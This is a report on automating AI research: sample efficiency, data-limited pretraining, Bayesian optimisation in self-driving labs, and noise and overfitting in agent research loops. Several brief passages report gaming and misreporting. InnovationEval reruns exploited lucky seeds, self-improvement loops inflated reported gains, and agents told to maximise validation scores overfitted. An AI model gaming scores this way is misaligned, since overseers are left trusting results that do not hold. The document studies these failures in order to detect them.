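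The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 combine earlier mechanics in new ways, which can expose wrong rules. For example, a player who believed that blocks always move four cells would probably get stuck eventually. But a rule only has to work until the last level, while a scientific theory has to keep working after the experiments that suggested it.

### What do closed games leave out?

ARC Prize does not treat Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. It describes the games as having fixed, deterministic mechanics and clear goals. Because the same action in the same state always has the same effect, a single failed prediction is enough to reject a rule. Research often requires more evidence, because identical experiments can give different results, as Karpathy's repeated training runs did.

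Every level in the games also has a solution, and the player can see when a level is complete. A researcher who has found no cure after a year doesn't know whether one more experiment would find it or whether the approach is hopeless. Researchers also have to decide which question is worth a year of work and what to measure. The games' designers have already made the equivalent choices, even though they don't tell the player the goal.

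The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called GPT-6 Astra impressive the day after its release, but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that we don't know "how robust" its ability to build models of new environments is (Marcus, 2026). One result from Owen and Bye's InnovationEval fits this concern. Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 private games, but could not match the gains of a published training method on InnovationEval.

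That evaluation covered a single method, and training experiments are also much slower and noisier than moves in a game, so we can't tell which difference held Astra back. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. To be very informative about research, the benchmark would also need results that vary between attempts and some problems with no solution.

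## How much more data do models need than people, and does it slow automated research?

The best models can work out a new game in fewer moves than most people, but only after training on at least tens of thousands of times as many words as a person encounters while growing up. Part of this gap comes from comparing unlike things, but larger models alone would probably not close the rest. So far the gap has made automating AI research more expensive but has not prevented it, because a laboratory pays for training once and can then run many copies of the model. The cost could rise when AI systems invent methods that people have not written about.

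### How large is the gap?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. That total requires 100,000 hours, or 15 hours a day for 18 years, which is practically all waking time. He compares it with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train leading models. The ratio of tokens to words is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion.

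These figures mix words with tokens, but correcting for this makes little difference. Three English words make about four tokens, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up AI*, so the ratios fall to 37,500 and 375,000. The number of words people hear is less certain. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, assumes that a child has encountered about 100 million words by the age of 13. Studies of very young children suggest they hear only a few million words a year. If people hear fewer words than Patel assumes, the gap between models and people is larger.

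A more serious problem is that the ratio compares how much data a model and a person have received, not how much each needed to reach the same ability. Ten trillion tokens give a model a working knowledge of many languages and most academic subjects, which no adult has, but the model may still fail at things that most adults can do.

Patel's evidence about later learning partly avoids this problem. An educated person might practise a textbook problem once or twice, and doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. After pre-training a model, developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning. However, a model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its input. It looks much less efficient when it has to learn by changing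 its weights.

### Would a larger model need less text?

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, perhaps people need less data because their brains are larger. We can test this idea with the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write it as

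*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *L* is the loss on new text, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Training takes about 6*ND* calculations. Write *a* for *A*/*N*^α, the loss due to limited size, and *b* for *B*/*D*^β, the loss due to limited data.

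1. Suppose a developer has split a fixed amount of computing between size and data in the best way. Making *N* 1% larger and *D* 1% smaller costs nothing extra. It lowers *a* by α% and raises *b* by β%. At the best split these effects cancel, so α*a* = β*b*.
2. The avoidable loss is therefore *a* + *b* = *b*(1 + β/α).
3. With infinitely many parameters, *a* is zero, so *b* can grow to *b*(1 + β/α) without making the total worse. Since *b* is proportional to 1/*D*^β, the developer can divide the data by (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

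With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data, or 1.2 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. That is still about 5,900 times Patel's human figure. Going from 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 4.5.

The calculation starts from the best balance of model size and data for a given amount of training compute. Developers often train smaller models on extra text instead, because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that leading models use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the best balance. If a model had a tenth of the ideal number of parameters and ten times the ideal amount of data, the formula would allow the data to be cut by a factor of about 200. That would reduce a 50,000-fold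 gap to about 250-fold, although part of the saving only reverses the developer's choice to use extra text.

The formula also treats size and data separately, so extra text should help small and large models equally. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens, with as many passes over the text as worked best. Larger models gained more from extra text. Their alternative formula is

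*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^ρ + *B*/*U*^(ρ/(1 + α)))^(α/ρ),

where *U* is the number of different tokens and the constants have new values. After fitting both formulas to the smaller amounts of text, Xu and colleagues predicted the losses at 400 million tokens. Their formula's typical error was about a fifth of Chinchilla's. If every model makes the same number of passes over its text, the same derivation gives a saving of (1 + 1/(1 + α))^((1 + α)/ρ), or about 2.5 with their constants. The experiments were tiny by current standards, but they give no reason to expect more from size than Chinchilla allows.

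Both formulas describe one family of networks trained in similar ways. A learner that works differently could need far less data, and Patel concludes that people are such learners.

### What do people know before they start?

Others think that fair comparisons would remove most of the gap, because people bring so much knowledge to a new task. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested the value of this knowledge with a simple platform game. In different versions, they replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, disguised which surfaces and ladders a player could use, or turned the game on its side. When they hid the main object cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and explored almost at random. A reinforcement learning agent played a smaller game about equally well with and without most of these cues, since it had never relied on what the objects meant.

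People evidently owe much of their speed in ordinary games to prior knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how much data they needed to acquire it. Evolution may have supplied it, though Patel objects that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which fit into 750 megabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Genes therefore can't contain anything like a trained model. They could contain a good learning rule, or drives such as curiosity that lead a child to useful experiences, but in that case people do learn more efficiently than models, as Patel claims.

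Another possibility is that people get the missing data through their senses. On one estimate, the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information per second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12. That is 15 times as much as a training set of 40 trillion tokens, which contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. Patel instead counts sensory experience as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would mean that leading models train on roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much data as a person receives. The estimates differ so much partly because each second of vision is usually very similar to the last, so it is unclear how much should count as new.

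People blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data, yet they are as intelligent as anyone else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, also makes this point and estimates that vision accounts for more than 99% of sensory data. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is strong evidence that people don't need such a large volume of sensory data. A small amount of the right kind, such as from handling objects and noticing what happens, could still matter a lot.

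Driving is the most sharply disputed example. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems on many lifetimes' worth of driving. The usual reply is that the teenager also has 16 years of other experience. Byrnes answers that no existing algorithm could learn from 18 years' worth of games, videos and books and then become a good driver after 30 hours of practice. If one could, he argues, the companies would have used it instead of their much harder approach.

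The limited memory of a car's computer may explain part of this. Tesla's Hardware 4 has room for about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. But limited memory doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated such fast learning on a large computer in a laboratory. People may also learn from imagined attempts, as some AI systems do. Byrnes counters that someone replaying events in their head isn't paying attention to new ones, so the replay doesn't add to their total data.

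### How far has training on limited text come?

Developers had little reason to use text efficiently while the web supplied plenty of it. That is changing because web text is growing much more slowly than the computing used for pre-training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth at about 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for computing. The researchers studied how good a model could become with 200 million tokens, close to Patel's human figure, and no limit on computing.

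Repeating the text lowers the loss at first, but eventually the model memorises it and does worse on new text. Kim and colleagues found that much stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, prevents this. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one. Averaging the predictions of several models trained from different random starting points helped even more.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, developed a cheaper way to get many models. They save a copy every two passes over the text, train later copies partly to imitate the one before, and learn how much each copy should count in the average. Xu and colleagues instead added a second version of each training passage with random tokens hidden, which makes memorising less useful. The table shows how many times as much text the comparison method would need to reach the same loss:

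| Study | Different tokens | Method | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | One model with strong weight decay | 2.09× |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | Average of five models | 3.75× |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | Infinitely many, infinitely large models (estimated) | 5.17× |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | Average of eight models | about 10× |
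| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | q0 | about 12.9× |
| Xu and colleagues | 200–400 million | Hidden tokens, infinitely large model (estimated) | about 1.3× |

The studies use different baselines, so their savings can't be compared directly or multiplied together. Xu and colleagues' baseline already includes strong weight decay, while Mandal and colleagues' is a version of nanochat. Kim and colleagues estimated that a single infinitely large model would give a 2.29-fold saving, barely more than the 2.09-fold saving they measured with 1.4 billion parameters. This fits the conclusion that increasing size alone helps little.

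Mandal and colleagues estimate from three multiple-choice tests that q0 reduces the data needed by a factor of 16, compared with 12.2 for the average of eight models. But q0's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 66.0% against 64.4%, with a standard error of about one point on each test, so the extra saving is uncertain. The method also takes 960 passes over the text. If models need 50,000 times as much data as people, even a 13-fold saving would leave them needing almost 4,000 times as much, and none of these experiments used more than 1.6 billion different tokens.

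Researchers have also tried to give models better priors before they see any text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) studied training on synthetic data, such as grids of symbols that change step by step under a hidden rule. Lee and colleagues had found that training on these grids first reduced perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, by 5.7% in their largest test. Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4% reduction, but the advantage disappeared when they chose better starting values for the network.

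When the synthetic stage used extra computing, it still helped models that then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When total computing was fixed, training on text alone gave a lower loss, even if the model had to repeat the same 100 million tokens. Synthetic data can therefore supply a useful prior when text is very scarce, but the synthetic data tested so far helps models far less than people's knowledge helped them in the altered game.

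For a research laboratory, teaching an existing model a new field matters more than training one from scratch. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a pre-trained model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The average of eight versions scored 40.6% on three benchmarks, while an earlier recipe had reached 39.2% with 73 billion tokens. They estimated that their method needed 17.5 times less data. Some of the saving came from better settings. Smaller batches accounted for 3.9 of the 10 points gained over the earlier recipe on the same 4 billion tokens, and the run with 73 billion tokens did not use them.

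### Does AI research need efficient learners?

Patel thinks inefficient training can be well worth its cost. No one would hire a person who had to read every public code repository before writing a program, but an AI developer can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. This works best for common tasks that a model can practise in advance, whereas research often involves unfamiliar ones. Patel leaves open whether AI systems without human-level sample efficiency can solve the remaining research problems.

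Much past AI progress came from work that doesn't seem to require human-level sample efficiency. Patel and Han combined public training recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on them. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes. Millidge had made a similar argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but noted signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that one class of algorithmic improvements, excluding the Transformer with well-chosen settings, has probably raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018.

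Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that automated researchers could make many such data improvements by trial and error. An agent can filter the text in a new way, train a model and compare the scores without first mastering a new theory. Autoresearch does much the same with changes to a training program. However, most of the data sets in Patel and Han's study were selected from the same collection of web pages, and the gains from better selection must eventually run out. Their models were also small, and data quality may matter less for large ones.

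### What if AI invents methods nobody has written about?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a later stage, when AI systems can do about as much AI research as people and begin to speed it up. These systems would be faster and more numerous than human researchers, but probably still worse at learning from little data. They would know current methods well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If they invented a replacement for the Transformer, no such material would exist for it, and they might be worse at using it than at using the old methods. Forethought calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

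Adding only a write-up to the next model's training data would help the model less than reading it would help a person. In InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5 did not match SDPO's gains even with the full paper. This fits the prediction, though the model may have understood the paper and had trouble running the experiments. AI systems could generate many worked examples of a new technique, but this would take time and compute.

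Forethought expects a second slowdown when training data must be better than anything people can produce. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their skills, but a system that has overtaken the experts must create better demonstrations itself, perhaps by thinking longer about each one. Reinforcement learning can already produce some such data. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together made the acceleration take more than twice as long.

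Forethought also argues that these delays would not stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. This assumes that the slowdown is the same at each step. If it instead doubled each time, from a factor of 1.5 to 3 to 6, because research was moving further from human-written material, all three advances would take 18 months. Forethought responds that better learning methods would eventually remove the slowdown, but it is hard to know how soon AI systems would find them.

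### Skills that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that efficient learning can't help when there is nothing to learn from. Most skills require practice, but for most jobs the training text contains only descriptions and advice, not a record of someone doing the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Simulated practice may teach the wrong lesson, because a system that doesn't yet understand a task can't reliably judge its own success. Reed's example is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark on which software maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept.

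Reed argues against the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. The argument is weaker for AI research itself, because a company can watch its agents fail at the real task and build exercises from those failures. But Forethought notes that even in AI research, there is plenty of data on coding and much less on judging which experiments are worth running.

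For work outside AI, Forethought replies that a learning algorithm can transfer even when a trained model doesn't. The program AlphaZero used the same algorithm to master chess and Go, although a network trained on chess is no use for Go. A better algorithm could therefore learn a job from recordings of people doing it. If 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience.

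That could work for jobs people already do, but recordings can't contain the result of an experiment nobody has run. Even a perfectly efficient learner may need at least one trial to find out whether an untested battery additive works.

### What the laboratories report

By autumn 2026, models were doing a substantial share of AI research despite needing large amounts of data. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by humans, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models and measures who led the work, not how much faster results arrived. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives an outside measure for one OpenAI project, the coding tool Codex. Contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second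 quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in a November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

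These reports count against the view that models must learn as efficiently as people before they can contribute to AI research. They don't show how much weak sample efficiency slows the work, because limited computing power or slow human review could also hold back progress. Nor do they test the paradigm tax, since today's agents still work mostly with methods that people invented and described at length. A direct test would give agents two techniques of similar difficulty, one with years of tutorials and code and one described only in a new paper, and compare how many experiments they need to make each work.

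## How can experiments be chosen so that few are needed, and when can the result be trusted?

Using a statistical model of the results so far to choose each next experiment can cut the number a project needs, often several-fold. This works best when people have already reduced the problem to a few adjustable settings. It is harder to know whether to trust the result, because every measurement includes some random error. The option that scores best in a long search is therefore usually worse than its score, and only new measurements can show by how much.

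Saving experiments matters more as ideas become easier to generate. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented.

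### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation is the standard method for choosing expensive experiments one at a time:

1. Run a few starting experiments, often at random.
2. Fit a surrogate model, which gives each untried option a predicted result μ and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. Combine the two numbers into a score with a formula known as an acquisition function.
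4. Run the option with the highest score, add its result to the data, refit the model and repeat.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar options give similar results. Suppose that before any testing, the predicted score for every recipe has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that one recipe then scores 0.72. If an untried recipe's score has correlation ρ with that of the tested one, its predicted score becomes 0.60 + 0.12ρ, with a standard deviation of 0.10√(1 − ρ²). A close variant with ρ = 0.9 has a predicted score of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.04. A very different recipe with ρ = 0.2 has a lower predicted score, 0.62, but the prediction is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

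One common acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty:

UCB = μ + κσ,

where a larger κ means more exploration. Another, expected improvement, is the average amount by which the new result would beat the best so far, *f*, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI = (μ − *f*)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), with *z* = (μ − *f*)/σ.

Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. With a best result so far of 0.72, two untried options might compare like this:

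| Option | μ | σ | *z* | UCB with κ = 2 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.02 | −1 | 0.74 | 0.0017 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.08 | −0.75 | 0.82 | 0.0105 |

B ranks higher under both formulas, although its predicted result is worse. A has a 16% chance of beating 0.72, by an average of only 0.01 when it does, while B has a 23% chance, by an average of almost 0.05. The upper confidence bound is higher for A only if κ is below two thirds. If B then scores only 0.62, the refitted model predicts lower scores for similar recipes, and the search moves elsewhere.

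When the aim is to understand the whole range of options, the best experiment is the one that most reduces the model's uncertainty. Using a model to choose experiments is called active learning, and Bayesian optimisation is the form of it that aims to find the best result.

Researchers can also save time by stopping weak runs early. Successive halving starts many runs on a small budget, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for the rest and repeats. Suppose 16 training programs get 5 minutes each, then the best 8 get 10 minutes each, and so on until a single program trains for 80 minutes. Even if every round starts from scratch, the total is 400 minutes, against 1,280 for training all 16 programs for 80 minutes. However, the method can drop runs that start slowly but would have finished well. For instance, a run with a low learning rate often does worse early in training and better at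 the end.

### How much do self-driving laboratories save?

In a self-driving laboratory, software picks the experiments and robots carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects measurements of how many experiments this saves. Its main measure is the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100. Random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of at least one result in the top 1%, so an algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

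The algorithms' lead over random sampling peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting, then shrank as random sampling caught up. For a battery electrolyte with four adjustable ingredients, the peak would come after 40 to 80 experiments.

Most of these benchmarks replayed old tables of results instead of running new experiments. That doesn't seem to explain the savings, because the seven acceleration factors from new physical experiments have a median of 18, though three come from one group's work on a single kind of structure. Selective reporting is a bigger worry, because only 40% of the 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues found included any benchmark, and laboratories with small savings had less reason to publish one.

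Random sampling is also a weak baseline. In a simulated search for the best temperature for a synthesis, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10, a speed-up of only 1.3 times. A harder test compared the algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a chemical reaction with ten dimensions. The chemists got 15% higher yields in the first five experiments, probably because they knew similar reactions, but the algorithm had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them.

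### Where does the method fail?

The acceleration factor tended to rise with the number of dimensions, because a larger space slows random sampling more than it slows the algorithm. However, none of the spaces had more than ten dimensions. If 10 to 20 experiments per dimension were still enough for 500 dimensions, a project would need 5,000 to 10,000 experiments. The surrogate would probably become useless first. In such a space, nearly every untried option is far from every tried one, so ρ is close to zero and the surrogate gives all the untried options much the same mean and deviation. A training program that an agent may rewrite freely is even harder to search, because it has no fixed list of settings.

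A poor surrogate can waste experiments even in a small space. On one four-dimensional problem, three different surrogates gave acceleration factors of 2, 4 and 8. Narrow peaks are especially difficult because a model that assumes gradual change will treat the area around them as flat. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the number of experiments rose in proportion to the steepness of the peak, and noise drastically increased the number for the steepest peaks.

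No choice of surrogate helps if the optimum lies outside the search space. If a chemist allows temperatures between 50 and 150 degrees and the reaction works best at 180, the search will settle on a worse temperature. A best result at 150 would suggest widening the range, but nothing in the results would suggest a catalyst that nobody thought to include. Many discoveries consist of describing a better space to search, whereas Bayesian optimisation only searches efficiently within the space it is given.

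### A language model as the prior

The chemists' early lead suggests giving the algorithm relevant information before it starts. In one study from the review, a surrogate that started from computer simulations of a structure needed a tenth as many experiments as one that started without them. Where no simulation exists, a language model may be able to supply a prior from its training text.

*Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) repeated tests of LLAMBO, a 2024 system that can use a language model to suggest the first settings to try. Suggestions based on a description of the problem led to better results than random or evenly spaced starting points, especially early on, and the fullest description worked best.

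But such a prior also favours familiar options. Suppose a language model rates option A as ten times as promising as option B, and the search multiplies expected improvement by that rating. A's score becomes 0.017 while B's stays at 0.0105, so the search tries A instead of B. If the search used only the square root of the rating, A would score 0.005 and the search would choose B again. The weight given to the prior can therefore change which experiment is run next.

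Two systems explicitly control how much prior advice influences the search. CALIPER, from *Evidence-Gated LLM Priors for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026), has a language model score every candidate in advance and fits a Gaussian process to the differences between those scores and the actual results. The scores keep their influence only to the extent that the results support them. *HapBO* (2026) uses a language model to turn an expert's plain-language advice into a map of promising regions and a separate level of trust, and limits how much the advice can affect the search.

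A language model could also replace the statistical method and choose the experiments itself. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested such agents on problems in genetics and molecular design. They then shuffled the experimental results so that they carried no information, and the agents did just as well. The agents had evidently relied on prior knowledge and learned nothing from the experiments. Gaussian processes and other classical methods consistently outperformed them.

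A newer agent did much better. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, had a robot mix red, yellow and blue dye with water to match a target's absorption of light at three wavelengths. Each campaign had 48 experiments, and the table shows how many it took to match the target:

| Target | Bayesian optimisation | Claude Opus 5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
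| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

This agent must have learned from its results, because the prompt called the inputs *x* and the outputs *y* and never mentioned dyes. It tested an equal mixture, then each liquid alone, and then fitted several kinds of response curve. The absorption of a dilute mixture is close to the weighted average of its ingredients' absorptions, so the first five measurements nearly determine the answer. The Gaussian processes had to learn this relationship from examples, starting with 12 random mixtures. By its twelfth experiment, the agent had already matched two of the three targets.

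There was only one campaign for each target and method, so chance may explain some of the difference. A Bayesian optimiser with better starting points and a more suitable surrogate would also have been a stronger baseline. The result suggests that current models can choose a good surrogate for a simple problem, which is a large part of what a human statistician would contribute.

Agents don't always use statistics when they could. In *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026), an agent with coding tools fitted a sound Gaussian process, but only once, late in its budget, and then went back to proposing recipes directly. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) proposes that the agent direct the search while a separate program handles the probabilities.

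### How lucky is the best run?

Two runs of the same training program usually give different scores, because a random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Dodge and colleagues with 2,100 training runs at identical settings, in which these two sources of randomness mattered about equally.

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 identical runs will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The scores of Karpathy's seven identical nanochat runs differed by up to 0.017. Seven runs span about 2.7 standard deviations on average, so one standard deviation was probably around 0.006. The best of 20 such runs would score about 0.012 better than average without any change to the program. The reruns in InnovationEval exploited this kind of luck.

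Establishing that a small gain is real takes many runs. To compare two programs, the number of runs that each one needs is about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the true gain in standard deviations. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. A gain of half a deviation takes about 63 runs per program, or 126 in total. That is ten and a half hours of five-minute experiments, but almost two and a half years of week-long ones. A gain of two deviations takes only about four runs per program, so when experiments are slow, it makes sense to look for large effects.

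Noise can also hide a success. An early draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) claimed that a training update could not teach an agent a particular click, because one run had scored 0 out of 14. When the researchers repeated the update with five seeds, the success rate ranged from 0 to 0.86. A research agent that tests each idea only once will abandon some good ones.

A loop that keeps whichever version scores better favours lucky scores at every step. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of test questions. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with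 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On one task, the score on the fixed set rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the 600 questions fell slightly.

Most rewrites after the first did harm, which makes the problem worse. A change that lowers true performance by one standard deviation of the noise still looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured effect is about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

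A version that won by luck can also block later improvements. If its recorded score is 1.87 standard deviations too high, a version that is truly half a standard deviation better will beat that score in only 9% of single runs. Hu and Tang saw signs of this effect, which they call lock-in, but could not tell how many real improvements it blocked.

In one set of experiments, stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve whole runs. Using a conventional significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on a question-sorting task, mainly because the test accepted too few changes. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions was more useful because it removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still typically off by about 6 points.

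Some research agents now check for noise. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs an unchanged program with several seeds to measure the noise, and later reruns its best result with new seeds. *AutoScientists* (2026) immediately accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations, but accepts a smaller one only if a second run also beats the current best. If the current best's score is accurate, a change that has no effect still passes 26% of the time under this rule, compared with 50% if one better run were enough.

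Retesting on new seeds can even reverse a comparison between search methods. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, at designing extra rewards to guide a learning agent. In the search, the best CMA-ES design scored 0.707 and the best random one 0.610. On new seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random ones scored higher, so the best scores became 0.596 for CMA-ES and 0.632 for random search. Picking the top scorers favours designs that got lucky, which would explain the falls but not the rises, so the choice of seeds may also have affected the scores.

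### Does the idea work, or only this version of it?

Running more seeds tests one program more thoroughly, but a research idea can be turned into many different programs. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several programs for each of four ideas, such as filtering out unhelpful data columns. The tasks were to classify rows of a table. They picked the programs that did best on one part of the data and tested them on another. In two set-ups, the chosen programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 percentage points, while new programs written from the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35.

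The first pair of figures is relevant to someone who wants to reuse the code, and the second to someone who wants to build on the idea. The average difference comes largely from a few tasks, and the median task showed almost no difference, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

Ning and colleagues ran each program with three seeds. Between 69% and 83% of the programs had the same accuracy with all three, so another seed often added nothing. They estimate that a second seed per program is worthwhile only if writing a new program takes at least about 10 to 13 times the resources of a training run. An agent that needs few resources to write a program should usually test an idea by implementing it again rather than by running another seed.

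### Why might agents overfit benchmarks less than feared?

An agent that checks hundreds of programs against the same validation set could overfit to it. Yet machine learning researchers have reused benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?* (Roth, 2026) attributes this to compression, since a successful strategy that fits into a few tokens has no room for memorised answers.

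Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, set out the mathematics behind this argument:

1. Take one model chosen without looking at the validation set. The chance that its average score on *n* validation examples differs from its true score by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).
2. Suppose the search can only end in one of *M* possible descriptions, each of which leads to one model. The chance that any of the *M* models is off by more than ε is at most *M* times as large.
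3. Setting this chance equal to δ gives ε = √(ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*)).

The margin grows slowly with the number of possibilities, *M*, because *M* is inside a logarithm. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for a single model and 4.2 points for a million. But if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token strings that the margin is about 20 points. This bound is too loose to explain the good results by itself. Bertran and colleagues argue that an agent would actually write only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

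Their experiments are more persuasive. A Claude agent developed models on eight data sets, using only scores from a validation set. Whenever it reached a new best, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a third tried to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data. The third agent matched or beat the original, within a 5% tolerance, in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty summary, it reached only the level of the first agent's first attempt. In a separate test, the first agent saw only whether each model was a new best, and did at least as well as when it saw full scores.

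The researchers also deliberately provoked overfitting by giving agents the validation examples themselves and telling them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was over 10% better than the score on data the agent had never seen. The summary test flagged all 38 of these results and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. A laboratory could use the same test to check an agent's results.

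A short strategy protects against overfitting only if the validation set is large enough. Hu and Tang's models overfitted badly even though their instructions were also short. This is consistent with the argument, because their loop tried about 80 versions on as few as 16 questions, for which the formula gives a margin of 50 points. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples for most tasks and far more for some.

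### Would a worthless result pass?

A score can hold up on new data and still measure the wrong thing. The October 2026 paper *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, which also ran the test with disguised discoveries, gives an extreme example. Scientists often look for a simpler description of a complicated system and require that it can predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero can pass this test, because it correctly predicts that zero will be followed by zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems while retaining no information about any of them, and more data would not have exposed the problem.

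This empty description is a null control, a candidate known to be worthless that a good test should reject. It always failed a second requirement, that one can recover chosen measurements of the original system. On 24 artificial systems with known answers, 47 of 72 null controls met the first requirement. None met both requirements, while all 24 correct descriptions did. However, when the program had to find the descriptions itself, only 17 of 24 passed.

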